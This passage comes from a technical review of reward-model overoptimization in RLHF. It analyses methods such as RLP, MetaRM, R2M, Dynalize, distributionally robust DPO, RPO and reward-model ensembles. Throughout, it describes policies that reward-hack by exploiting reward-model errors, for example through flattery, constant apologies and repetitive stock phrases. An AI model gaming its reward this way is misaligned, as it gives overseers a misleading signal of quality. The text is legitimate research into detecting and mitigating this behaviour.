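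They then describe a case where it could fail. The odd item is always a vegetable among fruits in the source data and a fruit among vegetables in the target data. The model could align the embeddings of fruits and vegetables and still learn the reward "not a fruit", which is right for every source list and wrong for every target list. They suggest using more varied target data, so that a shortcut based on one category no longer works. This is hard to arrange during PPO because the policy writes the target data, and its responses usually become less varied as training goes on.

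Aligned embeddings could also make it harder to notice when a reward model's scores may be unreliable. One warning sign is a large distance between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data. If developers measured this distance in DIAL's embeddings, it would be small by design, however much the policy had changed.

Wu and Choudhury did not run an experiment with a gold reward model. Such an experiment could settle much of this by checking whether DIAL lowers the scores of overrated responses in particular or of all unfamiliar responses.

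### Later work on changes of domain

Two studies from 2026 examine how preference training performs in new domains. In both, the researchers chose the new domain in advance, so the shift, unlike policy drift, does not depend on the reward model's errors.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of task and tested them on another, for example training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They adapted the models with target-domain fine-tuning or pseudo-labels rather than by aligning features. To create the pseudo-labels, they had a stronger "teacher" model write a response to each prompt, which they treated as preferred to the response already in the dataset. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to the human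 reference summaries.

| Training | Reddit (source) | News (target) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on human preferences, Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO on human preferences, Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DPO on pseudo-labels, Reddit | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| DPO on pseudo-labels, news | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Pseudo-labels from the news domain raised the win rate on news by 20 points, while those from Reddit raised it by only 5, so most of the benefit came from training on news rather than from imitating a better writer. Karouzos and colleagues also argue that online methods such as GRPO resist specializing in the source domain. The gap between domains is much smaller for GRPO than for DPO, but this is because GRPO did far worse on Reddit, not because it did better on news.

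The gains came with less varied summaries. Models trained offline on pseudo-labels scored 0.07 to 0.08 on a measure of how much 16 summaries of the same article differ in meaning, compared with 0.46 after ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit. About 10% of the summaries followed a template beginning with "The article discusses", which the teacher also tended to use, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The judge did not penalize the repetition, so the win rates did not reflect it.

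Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a small reward model on human labels, used it to label more pairs, and trained a larger reward model on those pairs. They tested the larger model on preference datasets that neither model was trained on. Good accuracy on the original dataset often did not carry over to them.

Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared distance between the larger model's internal features and those of a copy frozen before the training. It uses no target data and is meant to preserve general features the model already has, which is nearly the opposite of DIAL's approach of reshaping features to fit one particular target. For a large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the advantage over the small model from 1.5 to 8.2 percentage points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. With a Qwen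 model, the same transfer to Anthropic's data left the large model 2.6 points below the small one.

On unfamiliar datasets, models trained with ANCHOR fell an average of 5.5 points short of models trained on human labels from those datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only 0.2 points of this gap to the small model's labelling errors, so most of it would remain even with better labels. They leave reinforcement learning to future work, and their closest test to optimizing against the reward model is using it to choose the best of four responses.

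## Updating the reward model from the policy's unlabelled responses

A policy generates thousands of responses during training. Collecting them costs almost nothing, but finding out which ones people prefer is expensive. Wu and Choudhury used unlabelled responses to make the reward model represent new text similarly to old text. Other researchers have used them to create artificial preference labels, spread out the reward model's scores, or give the reward model extra inputs.

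These methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning in their developers' tests, but one of them mostly did worse than PPO when other researchers reimplemented it. Because the new responses have no human preference labels, each method relies on an assumption about which ones are better, and overoptimization can make that assumption false.

### Three ways to learn without labels

In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels (pseudo-labels), usually keeping only the confident ones. This assumes that the confident labels are mostly correct and that the errors have no common pattern. For example, a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in daylight could label photographs taken at night. Retraining on those labels can teach it what cats look like in the dark if the assumption holds, but if the classifier mistakes every animal with glowing eyes for a cat, retraining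 will reinforce the mistake.

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt to a new task in a few steps. In a common version, an inner step adjusts the parameters slightly for one task, and an outer step changes the starting parameters so that the adjusted model does better. This assumes that later tasks resemble the training tasks and that the outer step can measure success on them, which normally requires labels. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* uses a two-level optimization of this kind to train one general reward model, because collecting feedback for every new distribution would be too difficult.

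Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model while it is in use. The incoming data have no labels, so the adjustment needs a substitute objective, such as making the model's predictions more confident. Developers often update only a small part of the model, which is fast and limits the damage from a bad update. The method works only if improving the substitute objective also improves accuracy, which is not the case when the model already favors the wrong answer.

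### Reward Learning on Policy

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, proposed a method (RLP) that retrains the reward model once, after an ordinary run of RLHF. The trained policy generates ten responses to each of 20,000 instructions. RLP then trains a new reward model on the original human preferences and these responses, and trains a new policy against it, starting again from the SFT policy. The new policy may produce responses unlike those of the first, and RLP makes no further correction for this shift.

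RLP has two variants. Unsupervised multi-view learning (RLP-UML) treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, like photographs of one object from different angles. Extra layers turn the responses $v_1$ and $v_2$ into embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$, and training adds this term to the preference loss:

$$L_M = -I(z_1;z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z \mid v_2)\big)$$

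The mutual information $I$ measures how much each embedding reveals about the other, and $D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ is a symmetrized KL divergence. Minimizing the sum keeps what the two responses have in common and discards the rest, which Lang and colleagues regard as superficial.

Discarding the differences between two responses to the same prompt is an odd choice for a reward model, which has to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. However, training on the human preference pairs favors keeping those differences, and the extra layers could drop a difference that the reward model itself keeps. Discarding the differences seems to have little effect on performance. A version that only maximized the shared information had a win rate of 48.1% on the AlpacaFarm chatbot task, compared with 49.1% for RLP-UML.

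Synthetic preference generation (RLP-SPG) is a form of self-training. For each instruction, it works as follows:

1. A small language model groups the ten responses by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other.
2. If the largest group contains fewer than half of the responses, RLP-SPG discards the instruction.
3. Otherwise, the preferred response is the one in the largest group that the old reward model scores highest.
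4. The rejected response is a random one from outside that group.

RLP-SPG is based on the idea that when a model answers a question many times, its most common answer is the most likely to be right. This is reasonable for questions with a narrow range of answers. The method kept instructions such as explaining why the sky is blue, and discarded others such as describing the reign of Charles II or suggesting a fruit for a fruit salad. It therefore adds few labels for open-ended requests, where developers most need a model of human preferences.

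### Small gains and a weaker replication

Lang and colleagues tested RLP with Llama 7B. The table gives the percentage of responses that judges preferred to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In the second column, people judged models trained on human preferences, while the other columns use simulated preferences for both training and judging.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, simulated | AlpacaFarm, people | LLMBar | Vicuna |
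|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.7 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| RLP-UML | 49.1 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2 | 57.4 | 50.5 | 62.5 |

Both variants beat PPO in every column, but the margins are small. LLMBar has 100 prompts and Vicuna has 80, so RLP-SPG's advantage there is three or four prompts. AlpacaFarm has 805, but Lang and colleagues took its PPO results from an earlier paper instead of running PPO themselves.

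RLP-SPG's synthetic labels agreed with those of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the old reward model chose directly between two of the policy's responses, it agreed with the annotator 56% of the time. Two responses from one policy are often hard to rank, but such low agreement still suggests that the old reward model's scores said little about the quality of the policy's responses.

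Labels that are right only 59% of the time can still be useful. If the errors are random, a reward model trained on enough of these labels will learn the right ranking, but with smaller differences between scores. Systematic errors do not average out. The preferred responses in RLP-SPG's pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the reward model may have learned from the new labels to favor longer responses.

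Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented RLP-SPG for their comparison with OCRM. They relaxed the threshold to four matching responses out of ten and used a larger model for grouping, because both changes slightly improved the results. The table gives win rates measured with their gold reward model, with standard deviations over three runs where available.

| Task | Model | PPO | RLP-SPG |
|---|---|---|---|
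| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% (2.7) | 57.1% (9.7) |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

RLP-SPG outperformed PPO in only one of the four settings. The result for Pythia summaries is inconclusive, because the gap of 5.8 points is only about one standard error. RLP-SPG also had fewer training samples on summaries than PPO (200,000 versus 300,000), but two rounds of OCRM reached 71.4% with the same 200,000. The large standard deviation is itself a practical drawback, because a developer who can do only one run may get a much worse model than PPO would have produced.

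### When the responses agree on a mistake

RLP-SPG labels common answers as preferred, but in RLHF an answer can become common because the old reward model overrated it. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the policy has learned to give the wrong one 70% of the time. Among ten responses, the wrong answer will be in the majority 85% of the time and the right answer only 5% of the time, so nearly all the synthetic labels will favor the wrong answer. Training on them would make the policy give it even more often, increasing its majority in the next set of responses.

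The confidence threshold offers no protection because it measures agreement, and the responses agree. The same process would help if the policy were right 70% of the time, since voting amplifies the answers the policy already tends to produce. Voting is least useful when the policy has learned to exploit an error.

The old reward model's errors also enter the labels directly, because it selects the preferred response from the largest group. If it overrates confident assurances, the response it selects will tend to contain one. The rejected response is chosen at random, so the new reward model will learn to favor assurances as well.

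One summary in Ackermann and colleagues' paper may show this problem. The post asks whether a $500 video game is too generous a gift, and the policy trained with RLP-SPG repeats the post's title almost word for word. The gold model scored this summary $-9.82$, PPO's $-8.63$ and OCRM's $-5.41$. Copying the title is an easy way for ten summaries to agree, but one example is not enough to establish that this is why the policy did it.

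### MetaRM: spreading out the scores

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) began *MetaRM* by sampling two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at several stages of reinforcement learning. They found that the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses varied less across prompts as training progressed, and concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart.

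Another possible explanation is that the responses had become more alike. In the experiments in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect. A perfect judge of correctness would give every answer in such a group the same score, so similar scores are not always a fault.

MetaRM measures how far apart the scores of $k$ responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt are with

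$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each training step then has two parts, where $L$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the old labelled pairs:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

The inner step makes a temporary copy of the reward model and adjusts it so that its scores for the current policy's responses are further apart. The outer step calculates how the copy should change to fit human preferences better and applies that change to the original. Dou and colleagues argue that the reward model therefore learns more from labelled pairs that also help it distinguish the policy's responses.

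Because $J$ uses absolute differences, it does not depend on which response is better. If the reward model scores a flattering answer slightly above a more accurate one, the inner step makes this error larger. Only the old labels could correct it, and they may not include a similar comparison.

The formula can also bring scores closer together, the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a reward model gives $\theta$ points per 100 words, and people preferred the longer answer in 75% of old pairs whose lengths differed by 100 words. Ordinary training ends at $\theta = \log 3$, or about 1.10. MetaRM instead stops when the temporary copy reaches 1.10, which leaves the original lower. With $\eta = 1$ and two new responses that also differ by 100 words, the original ends at 1.00, so the new responses' scores are closer together than after ordinary training. Many meta-learning methods repeat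 the inner step before using the model, but MetaRM keeps the unadjusted parameters as the final ones.

A real reward model has billions of parameters and may behave differently. Dou and colleagues found that scores on new responses were more spread out after MetaRM than after ordinary training. The abstract of the later version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes alternating between the two objectives. If both steps change the stored parameters, the scores would spread out as intended.

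### Improvement for three or four rounds

Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM with Llama 2 7B over several rounds, retraining the reward model on the same human preferences in each round. People and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the SFT policy's on 100 prompts per task. The table shows the percentage of wins; the rest were ties or losses.

| Round | Harmlessness, people | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Summaries, people | Summaries, GPT-4 |
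|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 44 | 39 | 54 | 51 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 57 | 55 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 69 | 73 | 63 | 67 |
| 4 | 68 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 77 | 78 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 69 | 72 |

The human judgements are a strength, since most overoptimization experiments rely on a gold model. The policy improved for three rounds on dialogue and four on summaries, and then got worse. Each decline is small enough to be due to chance, but the win rate fell on all three tasks and according to both judges. On dialogue, the learned reward kept rising in the fourth round while the win rate fell. This is overoptimization, so MetaRM at best delayed the problem.

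It is not clear that MetaRM caused the delay. People preferred its responses to those of ordinary PPO by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries, but Dou and colleagues compared the best of several MetaRM rounds with a single run of PPO. They did not run the same number of rounds with an ordinary reward model, so the results do not show whether the inner step helped. In the OCRM experiments, most of the gain over PPO remained when the reward model stayed fixed and only the reference model for the KL penalty changed.

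The MetaRM paper also did not measure whether MetaRM ranked the new responses more accurately. Wider score differences on those responses would be an improvement only if the rankings were right. MetaRM's accuracy on held-out pairs from the original data was about the same as before, so the inner step did little harm there.

### R2M: using the policy's internal states

RLP and MetaRM retrain the whole reward model between runs of reinforcement learning. R2M, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, instead updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. It also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input. These are the lists of numbers that the policy computes internally for each token.

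R2M adds an attention layer that uses the reward model's embedding of a response to select relevant information from the policy's last-layer states. It then takes a weighted average of the result and the original embedding. The original embedding's weight starts at 100% and falls to a minimum of 60% or 70% by the middle of training, so the policy's states never dominate the score.

After each policy update, R2M self-trains the reward model on its own rankings, treating the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This resembles test-time adaptation in that only the attention layer and the scoring head change. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the attention layer has about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of the reward model's size. The policy already computes its hidden states during training, so obtaining them takes little extra computation,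 and Huang and colleagues describe the added overhead as negligible.

A further term in the loss is meant to keep scores from becoming too similar. It standardizes the scores in each group, converts them into probabilities and minimizes their entropy. However, standardizing removes how far apart the scores are, so scores of 1.00 and 1.01 give the same result as scores of 1 and 2. The term instead favors groups in which one response stands out. With eight responses, the entropy is 1.75 if four score high and four score low, but 1.06 if only one scores high. The term could therefore train the reward model to score one of several equally good answers above the others.

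The table gives results with GRPO. The dialogue columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a summary to the reference.

| Reward model | Qwen 2.5 3B, dialogue | Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring head self-trained | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
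| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Self-training the scoring head without the policy's hidden states helped a little on dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries by eight points. R2M did better than the fixed reward model on all three evaluations. In a separate test with Llama 3, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the fixed reward model's 28.4%. The hidden states were therefore useful.

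The contribution of the policy's states is less certain. Huang and colleagues tested the reward models on 1,024 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a range of models. Accuracy rose from 72.3% with the fixed reward model to 77.4% with Qwen's states and 78.6% with Llama's. The reward model improved, but this test did not measure its accuracy on the drifting policy's own responses. The gain may come simply from adding a second language model's representation of the text. Running R2M with the states of a frozen copy of the initial policy would show how much the gain depends on following the policy as it changes.

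Huang and colleagues also checked whether the hidden states differed between exploitative and ordinary responses. They sorted the responses by hand and measured how similar the states were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative responses, 0.75 among ordinary ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The states therefore contain information that could help a reward model detect exploitation.

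But the reward model must learn to penalize exploitation as well as detect it. Huang and colleagues illustrate overoptimization with a reward model that overrates apologies, which leads the policy to apologize constantly. In R2M, the apologetic responses would score highest and so become the preferred responses in the new training pairs. The hidden states could then help the reward model recognize apologies and reward them even more.

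The experiments do not show this happening. With Llama 3, responses averaged 2,011 characters under R2M and 2,216 under GRPO with a fixed reward model, so longer answers do not explain R2M's higher win rate. However, Huang and colleagues did not compare the learned reward with a fixed gold reward as the policy drifted. They report that R2M's reward rose higher than the fixed model's, but the two rewards are not comparable because R2M trains its reward model to separate high scores from low ones.

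### What unlabelled responses leave undecided

Each method uses the new responses differently, and each needs another source to decide which response is better:

| Method | Information from the new responses | Basis for deciding which is better |
|---|---|---|
| RLP-UML | What responses to a prompt have in common | Old human labels |
| RLP-SPG | Which meaning is most common | Majority vote and the old reward model |
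| MetaRM | How far apart the scores are | Old human labels |
| R2M | The policy's hidden states | The reward model's own scores |

Suppose the policy starts adding a list of sources to its answers, which the SFT policy never did. People might find the lists useful or distracting. The old preference pairs and the policy's unlabelled responses would be the same in both cases, so each of these methods would produce the same reward model, and more unlabelled responses would not help.

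Importance weighting has the same problem unless a few old responses contain lists of sources. If they do, people's choices between those responses and others are evidence of whether people like such lists. Unlabelled responses can show that the policy now writes these lists, but judging whether people like them requires labels or an assumption.

RLP appeared in March 2024 and MetaRM in May 2024, more than a year before Ackermann and colleagues described a gap in the literature. Both papers present policy drift as a distribution shift and adapt the reward model to it. Ackermann and colleagues describe RLP as closely related and distinguish OCRM from it by the consistency of OCRM's estimates. That distinction is fair in theory, but it makes OCRM a new method for adapting reward models rather than the first one.

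### Bringing in other sources of judgement

Several methods from 2026 also change the reward during training, and some use information beyond the reward model's own scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a different method, also called MetaRM, that scores the critiques a language model writes when it judges responses. As these critiques change, the method updates the scorer on one part of the data before using it on the rest. *RLAnything* (2026) trains a reward model to judge individual steps of a longer task. It rewards each judgement for agreeing with an estimate of the step's overall quality, and gives less weight to steps whose quality is uncertain. The paper proves that this improves the reward model's predictions of later outcomes, but ordinary conversations seldom provide such outcomes.

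Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its scores. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses and describes undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller language model then checks every new response for these patterns, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5.

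They tested this on counselling conversations and short stories, training a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps. The table gives scores on separate benchmarks.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the learned reward kept rising while both benchmark scores fell. Dynalize reduced the decline and reached a higher peak, even though its learned reward was lower. Without penalties, the exploitative policy also became repetitive, with about 60% of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" and almost every story containing "galactic", whatever the prompt.

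A vote among the policy's own responses would not have flagged either habit, because most of the responses shared it. The second language model could flag them because it had its own preferences about writing. It would miss any habit that it also preferred, so Dynalize assumes that the second model's preferences are sound instead of assuming that agreement among responses indicates quality.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found. The policy learned to exploit the retrained model too, and adding Dynalize's penalties during training still improved the results.

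## Training against the worst case: pessimism and distributional robustness

Adaptation methods fit a model to the distribution on which it will be used. Robust methods define a set of possibilities instead of estimating that distribution, and train the model to do as well as it can in the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimization uses a set of data distributions, while pessimism uses a set of reward functions consistent with the preference data.

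Researchers have tested distributional robustness in preference training mainly on new prompts and new annotators, which are different problems from policy drift. Pessimism about rewards addresses overoptimization more directly. In a 2024 experiment with gold reward models, it avoided the decline seen under ordinary PPO.

### The worst case within a radius

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training distribution $p$. Distributionally robust optimization solves

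$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\,:\,D(q,p)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_\theta]$$

where $D$ is a divergence, such as KL, and the radius $\rho$ sets how far the data may shift. The distributions within this radius form a "ball" around the training data. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares the method with robust control, where engineers guard against errors in their model of how a system behaves.

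Suppose 90% of the training pairs are about everyday conversation and 10% are about programming. A simple reward model has one setting $a$, with a loss of $a^2$ on conversation and $(1-a)^2$ on programming. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Within a distance of 0.2 from the training distribution, programming can make up as much as 30% of the pairs, and training finds the best setting for the mixture with 30% programming.

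| Radius | Best $a$ | Loss on conversation | Loss on programming | Average loss on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As the radius grows, the loss on programming falls and the average loss rises. At a radius of 0.4 the two losses are equal, so changing the mixture cannot raise the loss any further. If one model could fit both kinds of pair, there would be no trade-off, just as importance weights are unnecessary when the model is correctly specified.

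### New prompts and new annotators

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) apply this idea to reward models. For each batch of preference pairs, they find the weights within the radius that give the highest loss, and train on the weighted batch. In a batch of ten with a radius of 0.2, the hardest pair's weight rises from 10% to 30%, and the weights of the two easiest pairs fall to zero.

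A reward model based on Gemma 2B was trained on 400,000 pairs, and its accuracy was measured on RewardBench, a benchmark with prompts from other sources. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Radius | All categories | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% (0.4) | 66.8% (1.8) | 45.0% (0.4) |
| 0.1 | 72.7% (0.1) | 68.9% (0.3) | 44.3% (0.4) |
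| 0.2 | 72.9% (0.5) | 71.4% (1.6) | 42.5% (0.6) |
| 0.4 | 61.0% (4.0) | 52.1% (7.3) | 33.5% (3.7) |
| 1.0 | 46.4% (8.7) | 44.7% (10.9) | 32.3% (7.5) |

A small radius improved accuracy on reasoning, lowered it somewhat on hard chat, and barely changed the average. Accuracy fell sharply at a radius of 0.4. One likely reason is that many of the hardest pairs have wrong or arbitrary labels, so a large radius makes the reward model learn from noise.

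A robust version of DPO from Mandal and colleagues tolerated much larger radii. Its accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.5% on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Because these pairs involved no distribution shift, protection against shift cannot explain the gain. The extra weight on hard pairs may have helped for some other reason.

They also made PPO robust by giving more weight to prompts on which the policy earns little reward. This step uses the learned reward without correcting it. If the reward model overrates flattery on every prompt, a flattering policy will score well even on its worst prompts, so the method does not protect against that error.

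In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) propose two versions of DPO for cases where annotators' preferences differ from those of future users. KLDPO uses a KL ball, so each pair's weight grows exponentially with its loss. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance and approximates the worst case by penalizing losses that change sharply when the inputs change slightly.

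In one test, they trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it with rewards that increasingly favored anger. DPO's performance fell steeply as the preferences changed, while both robust versions remained stable. However, the robust versions' proven bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Whether a better analysis could close this gap is an open question.

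*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate radii for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and people's preferences. It guards against a share $\rho$ of the preference labels being reversed. Ordinary DPO keeps increasing the margin between the preferred and rejected responses' implicit rewards, but with this protection the best margin is $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or about 2.9 for $\rho = 0.05$. The limit applies only to responses in the preference pairs, so probability can still move to responses that nobody has compared.

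Under all three shifts at once, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters ranked 85.3% of pairs correctly when trained with TPO, compared with 84.2% with WDPO and 82.6% with DPO. Robustness did not help consistently across models. With Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO scored 86.7%, below the 87.4% of ordinary DPO.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and chi-squared balls to spans of tokens during policy updates. It tests the method on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the shift comes from the prompts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) treats "distribution shift" and "overoptimization" as names for the same problem, but its robust objective guards against changes in the preference data.

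### A ball that may not contain the policy

A policy trained hard against a reward model may end up outside any ball of practical size. In the earlier example with three responses, training raised the probability of the overrated response from 1% to 90%. The total variation distance between the policies before and after training is 0.89, whereas the reward models of Mandal and colleagues had already become much less accurate at a radius of 0.4. A ball large enough to contain the trained policy would also contain many distributions that no trained policy would produce. Guarding against all of them ignores what developers can learn by sampling from the policy.

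In practice, KL and total variation methods only reweight the pairs in the dataset, so they cannot add a response that nobody has labelled, however large the radius. The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs close to the old ones, but Jian and Yang rule out changes to responses on the grounds that the responses in an offline dataset are fixed. Their method therefore covers changes in groups, prompts and preferences, but not policy drift.

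Xu, Vemuri and colleagues distinguish changes in users' preferences from the mismatch between a trained policy and the policy that generated the data. They leave reward hacking to future work.

One alternative is to build the uncertainty set around the learned reward instead of the training data. The set then includes a wider range of possible rewards for responses further from the labelled ones. It no longer has to contain the policy's distribution, which can shift by any amount, but it must contain the true reward.

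### An adversarially chosen reward model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, trace overoptimization to distribution shift combined with uncertainty about the reward. With limited data, many reward models fit the preference pairs about equally well but disagree about responses unlike those in the pairs. They therefore look for the policy that does best under an adversarially chosen reward model:

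$$\max_\pi\;\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+L(r)\Big\}$$

Here $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy. For each policy, the inner minimization finds a reward model that fits the data but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. The constant $\eta$ sets how much worse the fit can be in exchange for a smaller advantage. If the data clearly show that the policy's responses are good, a reward model that rates them badly will have a high loss. The baseline is necessary because preferences reveal only differences between rewards.

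Liu and colleagues prove that, with $N$ preference pairs, the resulting policy falls short of any competitor the data cover by at most an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The data cover a competitor if a reward model accurate on the preference pairs cannot be badly wrong about the competitor's advantage over the baseline. The data need not cover other policies. The bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, and the proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. The result therefore addresses errors due to limited data, but not the misspecification on which Ackermann and colleagues base their argument.

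The objective looks hard to optimize, but it reduces to a simple loss in three steps:

1. Under certain conditions on the class of reward models, swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. The problem becomes finding the best policy for each reward model, and then the reward model with the lowest total.
2. The best policy for a reward $r$ is the reference policy tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Its average reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1.
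3. Rearranging the formula for that policy gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this for $r(x,y_0)$ cancels $Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes the DPO loss.

Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). Under DPO, probability can move to responses that nobody has compared. The added term reduces this shift by making the preferred responses more likely.

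The RPO experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. For each model, GPT-4 compared responses from the RPO-trained and DPO-trained versions on 150 held-out prompts.

| Model | RPO's win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, RPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 56.0% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 7.28 | 7.38 |
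| Gemma | 54.0% | 15.4% | 15.5% | 7.69 | 7.92 |

Every difference favors RPO, but most are small, and with 150 prompts a win rate of 56% could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report, as evidence of less overoptimization, that the preferred responses kept a higher probability during training with RPO than with DPO. The supervised loss directly trains for this, so it would probably happen even if the policy's own responses were getting worse. The gold-model experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is a better test, and in it RPO still declined under weak regularization.

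### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

A more direct form of pessimism lowers a response's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it. One way to measure this uncertainty is to train a group of reward models with different random seeds, called an ensemble, and check how much their scores differ. If the models disagree about a response, at least some of them must be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared combining the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are pessimistic, reduced overoptimization, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

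Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one robust objective. They treat the reward as uncertain and look for the worst distribution of rewards, with a KL cost for departing from the ensemble's scores. The result is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is close to the mean when $\beta$ is large and close to the minimum when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

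Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at $-1$. The mean is 0.6, and the robust reward is 0.18 with $\beta = 1$ and $-0.92$ with $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the variance formula gives $-6.5$, far below the lowest individual score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too pessimistic at small $\beta$, but still recommend it as a default because small ensembles estimate the shape of the distribution poorly. They offer no experiments, and a developer who uses the same $\beta$ for this formula and for a typical KL penalty could penalize disagreement far too heavily.

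Ensembles can also fail because reward models trained on the same data can share the same errors. If every model in the ensemble overrates confident assurances, their scores will agree, and the policy will receive no penalty for exploiting the error.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

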